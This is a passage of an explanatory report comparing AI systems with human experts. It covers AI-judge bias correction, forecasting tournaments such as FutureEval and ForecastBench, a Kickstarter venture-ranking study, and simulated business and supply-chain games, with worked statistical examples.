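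An AI judge can also be reliable on human work but unreliable on AI work. Nagl and colleagues applied the alternative annotator test to legal solutions written by people and by AI systems. Their main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, passed on the human-written solutions, beating three of five human graders, but beat none on the AI-written ones. All six judges they tried did worse on AI-written work. With five graders and at most 21 solutions per grader, the pass is uncertain, and the confidence interval for the share of graders beaten runs from 15% to 95%. Still, a study that checks its AI judge only on human work could miss grading errors on AI work that decide the comparison.

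Expert instructions can improve a judge considerably. Goldfarb and colleagues had Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, devise their own ways of assessing news sources, then measured agreement with the expert consensus on which sources were bad. Kappa was 0.03 for Claude's method and 0.30 for Codex's, compared with 0.79 for a judge built on the experts' written standards. That comparison favours the guided judge, because the consensus rested on the same standards and the other two had no way of knowing them. The guided judge's rank correlation with the experts on the overall quality of an answer's sourcing was only 0.37.

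### Correcting an AI judge with human grades

Researchers don't have to choose between a cheap, biased judge and a handful of expensive expert grades. They can have the AI judge grade everything, have experts grade a random subset, and use the subset to estimate the judge's bias. The method is called prediction-powered inference:

corrected win rate = AI judge's rate overall − (AI judge's rate on the subset − humans' rate on the subset)

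Suppose the AI judge's grades give a 70% win rate both overall and on the subset that humans also graded, where the human grades give 62%. The judge's bias is eight points, so the corrected overall estimate is 62%, the same as the humans' figure. If the subset happened to contain harder cases, the win rate there might be 66% by the judge's grades and 58% by the humans'. The corrected overall estimate would still be 62%, whereas the human grades alone would give 58%.

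The estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is, but its precision depends on how often the judge and the humans disagree. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance, which for win rates works out as

p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

Here p is the win rate from the AI judge's grades, n is the number of comparisons that only the judge grades, m is the number that humans grade too, d is the share of those m on which the judge and the humans disagree, and b is the judge's bias. Suppose the judge alone grades 1,000 comparisons and both grade another 100, with the figures above. The 100 human grades alone would give a win rate of 62%, with a margin of error of about 9.5 points. If the judge disagrees with the humans on 10% of comparisons, adding its grades shrinks the margin to 6.6 points, as if humans had graded about 200. At 20% disagreement the margin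 is 9.1 points, barely better than with the human grades alone, and at 30% it is 11 points, which is worse.

Many judges of open-ended work are in that last range. OpenAI's automated grader for *GDPval* disagreed with human experts 34% of the time. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a refined version of the method, which weights the judge's scores between 0 and 1 according to how useful they prove to be. With enough data, this version never does worse than the human grades alone, but the correction can still perform badly when there are very few human grades. The paper's software reports no corrected results from fewer than 15 human grades.

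The correction recovers the win rate the human graders would have given, including the effects of their noise and any bias they share. If those graders agree with each other 71% of the time and err independently, a corrected rate of 62% corresponds to a true win rate of about 69%. If they favour polished prose, the corrected rate is also biased towards it.

Ali and colleagues combine several of these safeguards in one grading protocol. Practitioners from the relevant department see human and AI work in random order, without labels, and mark it against a rubric. At least two people grade each task, and a third decides when they differ. When graders simply choose between two pieces, this gives the same result as a majority vote of three, and it takes an average of 2.3 gradings per comparison if the first two graders agree 71% of the time. A measure counts towards the final decision only if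 kappa is at least 0.6. Otherwise, the researchers revise the rubric and grade again. An AI judge scores everything, and the researchers use the human-graded subset to correct its scores. The AI system's assessment of its own work never counts.

Two graders who agree on 71% of evenly split comparisons, with a kappa of 0.42, would not meet that threshold. The standard is therefore demanding for open-ended work, and it could push a team towards criteria that are easy to agree on. The protocol is also largely untried. In the trial at the bank, Ali and colleagues did not record sample sizes or agreement between graders, and the graders were not always blind.

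## Forecasting tournaments scored against events

Forecasting is the main field in which organisers have repeatedly tested AI systems against groups of skilled people and scored both sides on what happened. Each side gives a probability, such as a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates in September, and at the end of the month anyone can work out whose forecast was closer.

Tournaments usually score forecasts with the Brier score, or squared error, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the three members of a panel give an event a 60%, 80% and 90% chance and it happens, they score 0.4² = 0.16, 0.2² = 0.04 and 0.1² = 0.01, an average of 0.07. The panel's forecast is the median, 80%, which scores 0.04. An AI system that scores 0.05 does better than the members' average but worse than the panel. If the event had not happened, the median would have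 scored 0.64, slightly worse than the members' average of 0.60, so a panel's advantage shows only over many questions.

The forecasts also have to come before the events. Some early claims that AI systems had caught up with the best forecasters came from backtests, in which researchers ask a system about past events and try to keep the answers from it. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, casts doubt on these claims. In one backtest of 177 questions, a language model scored 0.0934 and a human crowd 0.0952, but only after the researchers had statistically corrected the model's probabilities and not the crowd's. An informal attempt to repeat the result on other questions failed. Another system scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111, but the researchers found that 1.65% of its search results leaked later information. FutureEval and ForecastBench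 avoid this problem by asking only about future events.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

FutureEval is the closest thing to a contest between teams. The forecasting platform Metaculus has run it since 2024 and describes the method in *FutureEval Spring Results*. In early 2026, 173 bots (AI systems that submit forecasts automatically) competed on 297 questions. Ten people Metaculus calls Pros, chosen for their record on the site and their clear explanations, answered 99 of the same questions. The questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May (it was).

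The Pros had three days for each question, during which they could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in a comment section. The bots had only the last hour and a half of that period and could not see what the Pros had said. Metaculus then combined each side's forecasts by taking the median for yes–no questions and averaging the probability distributions for numerical ones. Like Delphi panellists, the Pros therefore fall between a pooled panel and a working team. *AI Forecasting in 2026* notes that Pros also use language models, so they are not a purely human baseline.

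A basic bot searches the news, gives the results to a model with about 30 lines of instructions, collects five forecasts and submits a combination of them. The instructions are to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome. More elaborate bots run several research tools side by side and use several models. Hobbyists built seven of the spring's top ten bots.

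Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer and took the top ten as the bot team. Using separate questions avoids the unfair advantage of picking winners after seeing the scores, and it resembles how Metaculus chose the Pros based on past performance.

The two teams' combined forecasts then receive a head-to-head score. For a yes–no question on which the event happens, it is

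100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

If the event does not happen, the formula uses the probability each team gave to that outcome. Suppose the bots give the event a 70% chance and the Pros give it 80%. The bots lose 13.4 points if the event happens and gain 40.5 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 80%, they lose 2.6 points on average.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros led by 0.26 points a question in summer 2026. A team would lose by about that much if it said 77% whenever its opponents correctly said 80%. The p-value was 0.935, so two equally accurate teams would finish at least this far apart 93.5% of the time. A year earlier the gap was about 20 points, roughly what the team would lose by if it said 50% instead of 77%.

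| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

The improvement between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is too large to attribute to chance, but the further change from spring to summer could be due to chance (p = 0.784). The intervals imply that the score's standard deviation across questions fell from about 42 points in Q2 2025 to 18 in spring 2026. This could mean that bots made fewer confident mistakes, but a set of questions on which both sides agreed would have the same effect.

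Confident mistakes have a large influence on this score. If the bots give an event a 1% chance, the Pros give it 10% and it happens, the bots lose 230 points. Over 99 questions that moves the average by 2.3 points, more than the whole gap between the bots and the Pros in spring. That season the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the averages were close.

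### Individual rankings and very large teams

People did better in the individual rankings. Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four. Metaculus treats these rankings as less reliable than the team result because, with so many competitors, luck will put some in the wrong order. The rankings may also favor the Pros, who could read one another's forecasts before settling on their own, while each bot worked alone. A Pro's individual score therefore probably includes some benefit from the group.

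Pooling bots into small teams improved their scores. The spring's top-ranked bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team on its own, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Scores got worse as teams grew beyond ten. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about the same as the best bots in 2024. A team of all the bots gives weak entrants the same weight as strong ones, and many of the spring bots were Metaculus's own, running different models on identical instructions. A comparison that pools every available AI system may therefore badly understate what a well-chosen team can do.

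The type of question may matter too. In spring the bot team trailed by 2.51 points on yes–no questions and 5.02 on multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.47 on numerical questions. Metaculus warns against relying on such small samples. Bots can also have an advantage on numerical questions because they submit a distribution as data, while people draw theirs on a screen. Some bot makers used this to put all their probability on whole numbers, until Metaculus changed the format of the affected questions.

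AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest of about fifty questions a season. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people came first and second in spring 2026 and a system from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by late August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, nevertheless compares these results to exhibition matches. With fifty questions and many entrants, a single ranking depends a lot on luck.

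### ForecastBench and its 2024 superforecasters

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger contest with a less direct human comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and releases 500 yes–no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which the institute generates from public data series, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots over the next few weeks than its recent average. The other half are "market questions", which it takes from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two types have equal weight in the overall score.

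The benchmark's human baseline is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024 (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*). By August 2026, 521 of their dataset questions and 57 of their market questions had resolved. Today's AI systems answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust for question difficulty before it can compare them with the superforecasters.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), explain how to adjust scores for question difficulty. For a market question, difficulty is the Brier score of the market price, and the adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus this difficulty. If the market price is 60%, a forecaster predicts 70% and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07. A negative score means that the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions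 have no market price, so a statistical model estimates every forecaster's skill and every question's difficulty together, much as a rating system compares chess players who have never met but have opponents in common. The superforecasters answered the same questions as the 2024 models, which shared questions with later models, and so on to the present. Each link in this chain adds uncertainty to the comparison between superforecasters and current models.

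In that October 2025 update, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The trend pointed to parity in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the gap was 0.017 by January 2026.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading AI system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median (p = 0.41). So were systems from xAI (p = 0.16 and 0.15) and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14). These are one-sided tests, so 0.41 means that a system as accurate as the superforecaster median would score at least this far behind it 41% of the time. Cassi AI's system was also the first AI to rank above the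 superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers these the better test of human-like judgement because many concern novel, one-off events.

Each of these AI systems combines several forecasts, as a small panel would. xAI's early entry averaged eight forecasts from one model. Cassi's breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent evidence, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh the reasoning behind them. An earlier complaint that ForecastBench set one model against a crowd therefore no longer applies to the leading entries.

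### Why "indistinguishable" does not mean equal

A high p-value shows that the data are compatible with equal accuracy, but they may be just as compatible with a lead for either side. A small enough study will miss almost any difference. If the Pros' true lead in FutureEval were 1.25 points, as measured in spring, and scores varied as much as they did then, Metaculus would need about 1,650 shared questions, rather than the 99 it had, for an 80% chance of detecting that lead.

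To show that two teams are practically equal, a researcher has to decide beforehand how big a difference would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies inside that margin. One possible margin is five points, about what a team would lose by saying 66% whenever the true chance was 80%. The spring interval, −4.87 to 2.37, lies just inside it, but the summer interval does not, even though the measured gap was smaller, because the summer scores were noisier. Weighting the two seasons by their precision puts the bots about one point behind, with an interval from roughly four points behind to two ahead. A large lead for the Pros is therefore unlikely on questions of this kind, but a small lead for either side remains possible.

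ForecastBench's p-value of 0.14 falls short of the usual threshold for declaring the superforecasters better, but it is weak evidence of a tie. The institute concludes that its results fit parity better than an AI lead. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) goes further, writing that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top human performance on traditional questions. The FutureEval and ForecastBench results support rough equality, but they don't yet establish that AI forecasters are better.

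### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment disputes even the claim of parity. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. But several of its objections are sound, and the institute had already acknowledged some of them.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published in July 2026, objects that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from a single exercise in 2024. The institute agrees that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. This doesn't necessarily favour the AI systems, since an error in the chain of comparisons could go either way. But forecasters now have much better AI tools, which have probably improved human forecasts in ways the old baseline doesn't capture. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, already an old model, improved accuracy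 by 24% to 28%.

The old baseline also makes the published scores easy to misread. ForecastBench now reports an index from 0 to 100 on which higher is better. In April 2026, the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the best AI system 75.8. By August the figures were 75.6 and 76.6. Dominus shows that the superforecasters' fall of 4.7 points had nothing to do with their forecasts. The index is

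100 × (1 − √(adjusted Brier score + C))

where C is the market's average Brier score over all the questions in the pool. The superforecasters' adjusted score stayed at −0.0173, while C rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as harder questions entered the pool. Rankings on any one day are unaffected, but a comparison between April and August mostly reflects the change in C.

A stronger objection is that the superforecasters were not working as they normally do. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says that they faced many questions under severe time pressure, did not work in teams, and averaged around eight forecasters per question. The company says its own assignments typically use at least 16 forecasters, appoint people to challenge the forecast, and allow updates. It also cites randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project, the research programme behind superforecasting,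 in which teams consistently outperformed individuals. ForecastBench therefore compares AI systems with the pooled forecasts of people working separately and in a hurry. FutureEval comes closer to a comparison with expert teams, since its Pros could talk to each other and had three days. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as evidence that people were still well ahead, but the spring and summer 2026 results, published later, no longer support that.

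Good Judgment also thinks the questions suit machines. Forecasters can do well on dataset questions by looking up a long series and calculating how often something has happened, and developers can prepare for them because the question templates are public. Some market questions are similar, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. The institute accepts that AI systems may have an advantage on dataset questions, which is partly why it drew attention to Cassi's result on market questions. De Neufville's experience suggests that data lookup and judgement are harder to separate than Good Judgment implies. Preseen's system read Amharic election results in official Ethiopian documents to answer one question and followed Vatican newsletters to answer another. De Neufville now suspects that people often rely on judgement because the full analysis would take them too long.

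The last of these objections is that a system could win by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey participant who warned that, with enough evaluations, some system would eventually pass the human score by chance. If 20 independent entries each had a 10% chance of finishing ahead through luck, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did. Something like this seems to have happened in March 2026, when four Google DeepMind entries stood above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. By mid-April three had dropped back. To limit such reversals, the institute waits 50 days before adding an entry to the main leaderboard. In July, however, 17 entries were ahead on the preliminary leaderboard. Luck is a less convincing explanation for 17 than for one, although the entries answer overlapping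 sets of questions, so a favourable batch could lift many at once.

The institute has responded mainly by planning to collect new data. In July it announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with updated dataset questions and questions about ranges of values. It does not appear to have published results from the round by early December, and in mid-November Alexander was still citing the July announcement. Good Judgment expects little from the round if the superforecasters again work alone, because that would update the baseline without testing a team.

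### Entries that copy the market price

On the main leaderboard, forecasters receive the current market price with each market question, so they can do well without any judgement of their own. Bastani and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given and were identical to them on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus calculated how a forecaster who only copied market prices would score. The adjusted score subtracts the market's own Brier score, so copying the price from the day forecasts were due would give exactly zero, or 72.26 on the index in August 2026. But the price on the question sheet is ten days old by then and slightly less accurate, and copying it gives 70.93. The superforecasters are 4.67 points above that score, and Cassi is 5.67 points above it.

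Most entries do worse than copying the market price. Dominus tested 527 of them against the market and found 442 significantly less accurate. After a correction for running so many tests, none was significantly more accurate. Only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) come close to significance. If none of the best 90 entries had a real advantage, about two would still pass an uncorrected test by luck. But other people had singled out these two before the analysis, so they were not chosen just because they had the best of 527 results. There is decent but inconclusive evidence that both add information to the market price, and much weaker evidence about which adds more.

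Ordinary models depend heavily on the market price. Without it, the institute's own basic models scored 51.5 on market questions, where always answering 50% scores 50. With it they scored 68.1, still below the copier. These models had no search tools, so their results are weak evidence about Cassi's system, which does its own research. But Cassi's system also uses the price, in a step where a model reviews any forecast that differs a lot from it. In January, the version with this step beat the version without it by nearly 0.01 Brier points, more than half of Cassi's gap to the superforecasters at the time.

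The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some of their written explanations refer to them, so the comparison is fair in that respect. A sensible forecaster should use a good price when there is one. The result is harder to apply where there is no market price, as when a tumour board discusses a patient or a lawyer decides whether to settle. An AI system that is excellent at adjusting a crowd's estimate may be much less good at making one from scratch.

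A *Financial Times* test, summarised by Good Judgment, points to the same limitation. The newspaper backtested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024 and found that it matched the market but did not beat it. According to its own explanations, the system had relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system at one point fell below 90%. One correct forecast at 100% is weak evidence of better judgement, since a merely overconfident forecaster would have done equally well.

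Good Judgment has since offered more evidence that people can beat a market. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports an average Brier score of 0.086 for the superforecasters over 16 races, compared with 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. The calculation assumes a Democratic win in Alaska, where counting was unfinished, but a Republican win would have widened the gap. Sixteen races on one night share the same national swing, so they amount to far fewer than 16 independent tests. The comparison did not include an AI system.

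### What a probability leaves out

Forecasting is only part of a professional's job, because someone first has to decide what to forecast. A company thinking of buying a competitor could ask whether regulators will block the deal, whether the competitor's engineers will stay, or whether a cheaper product will make the whole market unattractive. In a tournament, the organisers choose the questions and write the rules for deciding the answers. Good Judgment says that when it tried using AI systems to write forecasting questions, they assumed data existed when it did not, left the criteria ambiguous and missed the political context. These were informal trials by a company with an interest in the result, but neither FutureEval nor ForecastBench tests how well AI systems come up with questions.

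Choosing an action also requires forecasting each option's consequences. Alexander lists such conditional forecasts among the open challenges for AI systems. The company needs to forecast its profits both if it buys the competitor and if it doesn't, but only the forecast for the option it chooses can be scored against events. It then has to decide how much risk to accept for the extra profit. Even with an accurate survival probability, a frail patient considering surgery still has to decide whether a few more months of life are worth a long and painful recovery.

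Finally, professionals have to persuade other people, because a correct 80% forecast is useless to a client who doesn't believe it. Metaculus selects its Pros partly because they explain their reasoning well, but the tournament scores only their probabilities. De Neufville argues that decision makers need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change its chances, and that they have never been able to get this from a single number. AI systems can answer these questions far more quickly and cheaply than a reconvened panel, which de Neufville thinks could make forecasting useful to many more people. A score based on probabilities can't measure whether explanations from AI systems lead to better decisions.

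## Business decisions scored in money

Business decisions are usually choices, such as which venture to back, what price to charge or when to borrow, rather than the probability estimates that forecasting tournaments score. Researchers can score these choices by their financial results, without an expert grader, if they wait for the real outcome or simulate it. They have done both, with mixed results.

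### Thirty live ventures

The best test with real outcomes used Kickstarter, a website where the public pays in advance for new products. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) chose 30 American technology projects that were raising money around the start of November 2025, including a robot carpet cleaner and an app for finding basketball games. All launched after the tested models' training data ended. GPT-5 condensed each campaign page into about 500 words, leaving out the product's name, the platform and the money raised so far.

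Each of 19 models compared 30 projects in pairs. For each pair, the model read both summaries, wrote a short analysis and named the project it expected to raise more money. It judged all 435 pairs in both orders, for a total of 870 judgements per model, and each project's rank was based on its number of wins. The main score is the rank correlation between this ranking and the money each project eventually raised, where 1 is a perfect match and guessing would average 0.

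The human side consisted of 346 American managers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and three people the paper calls MBA-trained investors. These three were current students or recent graduates of a leading business school who had worked in fields such as investment banking, consulting or venture capital. Each ranked all 30 summaries alone, on paper and on camera, without AI or a search engine.

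| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Rough 95% interval | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 0.52 to 0.87 | 79% |
| Average of the 19 models | 0.51 | – | – |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 0.11 to 0.70 | 67% |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 | −0.18 to 0.52 | 56% |
| Weakest of the three investors | 0.04 | −0.32 to 0.39 | 52% |

The paper gives the best investor's accuracy on pairs as roughly 60% in the introduction and 67% in the results section. The University of Michigan's announcement, Smelser (2026), *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, repeats the lower figure as three in five, but 67% fits a correlation of 0.45 much better.

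### Why pooling did not help

Each manager compared only three pairs, so nobody saw more than six of the 30 projects. Together they made 1,038 judgements, little more than one for each pair in each order. The researchers added up each project's wins, as they had for the models. This produced a single ranking that combined the judgements of hundreds of managers, quite unlike the ranking of a panel whose members all consider every project.

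Pooling like this can still produce an accurate ranking, because each project appeared in about 69 judgements. If every manager had been right on 60% of pairs, with independent errors, each place higher in the true ranking would have added about 0.48 expected wins, and the projects' expected totals would have had a standard deviation of 4.1 wins. Luck would have added scatter of about the same size. The pooled ranking would then have correlated with the true one at about 4.1 / √(4.1² + 4.1²) = 0.71, nearly as high as Gemini's.

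Independent judges who were right only 52% of the time would produce the actual figure of 0.19. Either the managers were barely better than chance, or they shared mistaken ideas about what sells, which pooling their judgements cannot remove. Their incentives may not have helped. They got $7.50 for about 15 minutes' work, and their accuracy determined who could win a bonus, but the consent form described accuracy as agreement with "the collective wisdom of the crowd".

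Csaszar and colleagues also combined human and AI rankings, by putting each forecaster's scores on the same scale and adding them with equal weight. Gemini and the best investor together reached 0.67, less than Gemini alone. The correlation of such a combination with the outcome is approximately

(r₁ + r₂) / √(2(1 + r₁₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two forecasters' own correlations with the outcome, and r₁₂ is the correlation between their rankings. A result of 0.67 implies that Gemini and the investor correlated at about 0.58. They would have had to correlate below 0.29 for the combination to beat Gemini. At 0.58, even the best possible weights would have left the result at about 0.74, because the investor's ranking contained almost no useful information that was missing from Gemini's.

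Adding GPT-5 Mini to Gemini gave 0.77, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The three best models together reached 0.69, and pools of all the models or all the humans also scored lower than Gemini alone. "If you include a human in the mix, performance decreases," Csaszar told the university. His remark applies to averaging finished rankings. The investors never discussed the ventures with each other or with a model, so the study did not test whether discussion would have helped.

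### How firm the result is

The intervals for Gemini and the best investor overlap, but both ranked the same projects, so the right test is of the difference between their results. Csaszar and colleagues randomly resampled the 30 projects 10,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. Gemini's lead of 0.55 over the pooled managers had a p-value of 0.001. Its lead of 0.29 over the best investor had a p-value of 0.063, which is significant at the paper's 10% threshold but not at the usual 5%.

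Gemini was also the best of 19 models, which nobody could have known beforehand. The average model was only slightly ahead of the best investor. A second set of 26 projects, which no humans ranked, is a fairer test of a model chosen in advance. On that set, Gemini scored 0.63 and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 0.69, while GPT-5 Mini fell from 0.71 to 0.49. The second set was harder because more of its projects raised almost nothing. Gemini's skill therefore looks real, but its score of 0.74 on the first set probably overstates it.

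An investor may care more about finding the few big successes than about the whole ranking. The managers' top five projects raised 85% as much as the five most successful ones, compared with 50% for the best investor's top five and an expected 19% for five chosen at random. But two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 78% of the money that went to the five most successful, so this score mostly depends on whether a forecaster picked both.

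The paper's list of projects also suggests that the task was easier than the phrase "strategic foresight" implies. The eight projects that raised the most were all physical products. A rule that ranks all 13 physical products above all 17 apps, websites and software projects, with no other distinction, has a correlation of 0.63 with the money raised. Such a rule is easy to find after seeing the results, but this one also has a correlation of 0.58 on the second set. Like the parole board's count of favourable factors in 1928, it beats the experts. Gemini and GPT-5 did better than the rule on both sets, so they picked up more than this one distinction, but much of their lead over people could still come from knowing what Kickstarter's customers tend to buy.

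An investment committee would question the founders, check their claims, call people who know the market and argue about the price. None of the human forecasters worked this way. Csaszar and colleagues compare their result with Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov at chess, but they do not claim an equivalent victory in strategy, partly because nobody knows who the world's best strategist is.

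### Running a simulated battery company

A live trial runs only once, and its result depends heavily on luck. *Zero alpha*, a blog post about a contest in which language models traded with real money, finds that none of the models did better than random trading strategies. Researchers can replay the same years many times in a simulation, which makes it easier to separate skill from luck.

In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) used Back Bay Battery, a business-school simulation in which the player manages a battery manufacturer for eight years. At the start, an established battery brings in about 80% of revenue, and a new technology, the supercapacitor, brings in the rest. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a limited research budget. Around the fourth year, sales of the established battery fall whatever the player does. Supercapacitors need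 several years of investment before they sell well, but their sales can then grow very fast. The game ends early if the player misses sales forecasts too badly or makes a loss three years in a row.

The human players were 249 second-year MBA students at a leading American university, in five cohorts from 2018 to 2025. Each played alone, and only the first attempt counted. Their average total profit was $62.1 million, with a standard error of $5.1 million, which implies a standard deviation of about $80 million across students.

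Allen and McDonald tested 21 proprietary and 13 open models. They changed the names of the company, products and markets, because several models could explain how to win the original game. None could give useful advice about the renamed version without seeing it. The composite score gives equal weight to total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue in the final year, each scaled so that the best run gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

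OpenAI's o3-mini came first, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the students' average. The newer and generally more capable GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 scored below it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro earned high profits from the old battery but invested little in the new technology. GPT-5's stated reasons were long lead times and a poor fit with current market demand.

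How bad that is depends on how the score weights the three measures. With equal weights, a run with the highest profit (1), low revenue (0.2) and no supercapacitor sales (0) would get 0.40, and a run with 0.5 on all three would get 0.50. If profit counted for half of the score and the other two measures for a quarter each, the first run would score higher, at 0.55 to 0.50. Neither the students nor the models had been told which result to maximise, so the newer models may look weaker partly because they were maximising a different result. When Allen and McDonald told the models to concentrate on the new technology, the newer ones improved only slightly, while o3-mini overinvested and did much worse.

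The ranking also depends on the dismissal rule. In a version without early dismissal, GPT-5.2 came first and o3-mini dropped noticeably, because its cautious pricing had helped mainly by keeping it in the job. According to heise online's *AI as boss*, GPT-4o beat student players on almost every measure in an earlier experiment with another business simulation, but the virtual board fired it sooner than any student because it coped badly with unexpected events such as a market slump.

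### Two finance experts against eleven models

People did better than AI systems in EnterpriseArena, a simulation of a consumer lending company over 132 months. Han, Qian and colleagues published it in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (March 2026). The player is the finance chief and starts with $15 million in cash. Each month, the player either closes the books, tries to raise money or does nothing. Closing the books is the only way to get an accurate picture of the company's finances. New funding may not come through, and when it does, it arrives one to six months later. If cash falls below zero, the game ends with a score of zero. Otherwise, the score is five times the final year's revenue, plus cash, minus $5,000 for each request for information.

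| Player | Average score | Runs survived | Average of surviving runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | $152.2M | 100% | $152M |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $78.8M | 80% | $99M |
| GLM-5 | $29.2M | 20% | $146M |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $26.1M | 50% | $52M |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $20.0M | 20% | $100M |
| Llama-3-8B | $16.1M | 20% | $81M |
| Qwen3.5-397B | $16.0M | 20% | $80M |
| GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Small-24B, Mixtral-8x7B | $0 | 0% | – |

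The human baseline is two finance professionals, with more than eight and more than 14 years' experience, who each played the game alone. Han and colleagues report an average and spread that imply one scored about $131 million and the other about $173 million. One apparently raised about $110 million without borrowing, while the other raised about $304 million, half of it as debt. Two people are far too few to establish how well finance chiefs do in general. A standard t-test comparing them with Qwen3.5-9B gives a p-value of about 0.08, but the test is poorly suited to scores that are often zero. Two experts with the same stated experience also checked the simulator's finances. If they were the same people, they knew the game better than any model.

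Most of the gap between the models and the experts comes from whether their companies survived. GLM-5's single surviving run scored about $146 million, close to the experts' average, but its other four runs went bankrupt. The experts closed the books in 94% of months and raised money early, before a downturn that bankrupted most of the models between months 40 and 60. GPT-5.4 looked around in the first month and then did nothing in 99% of months. That is a serious failure, but instructions to review the accounts every quarter might have prevented it. The study is therefore better evidence about these models in one particular setup than about how well an AI system could do.

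The models tested are also old by now and did not include the largest Claude models. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published EnterpriseArena results for stronger ones. The nearest evidence comes from a different simulation, in which models start with $1 million and run a startup for 500 days. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached $47.15 million in its best run, and that 11 of the 14 models never finished above the starting amount. GPT-5.5 made $21.3 million in one run and went bankrupt in the other two. Stronger models can evidently do much better at this kind of task, but their results still vary greatly from run to run.

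### Teams in a simulated supply chain

Human players do form teams in the Beer Game, a supply-chain simulation from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and every week each decides how much to order from the next one up the chain. They aim to minimise the whole chain's costs, but deliveries take about two weeks and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Small changes in demand often cause wild swings in orders further up the chain.

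Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced the four players with AI agents and compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students in 12 cohorts. In the best setup, the agents' costs were up to 80% lower than the student teams'. That setup included tuned instructions, limits on orders and a coordinator that shared data between the agents. Players in the standard game cannot communicate, so the 80% figure compares a well-designed system with teams whose members could not talk to each other as they usually would. Without shared information, many older models had costs about ten times as high as the students'.

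The result also depends heavily on the setup. *AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans*, by the company happily.ai, describes a Beer Game run with Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than the small Qwen model in the best setup. A separate agent made each station's decision, with no feedback between agents, and the chain cost 2.6 times as much as human teams' chains. One company's run is weak evidence, but it fits what Long and colleagues found about sharing information.

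### What fixed rules can show about judgement

In a simulation, rules that the players can't see determine the results, so researchers can check decisions against them. A researcher can start every player from the same position and find out what would have happened if a player had borrowed a year earlier, which is impossible with a real company. Repeated runs also expose unreliability that one good result would hide.

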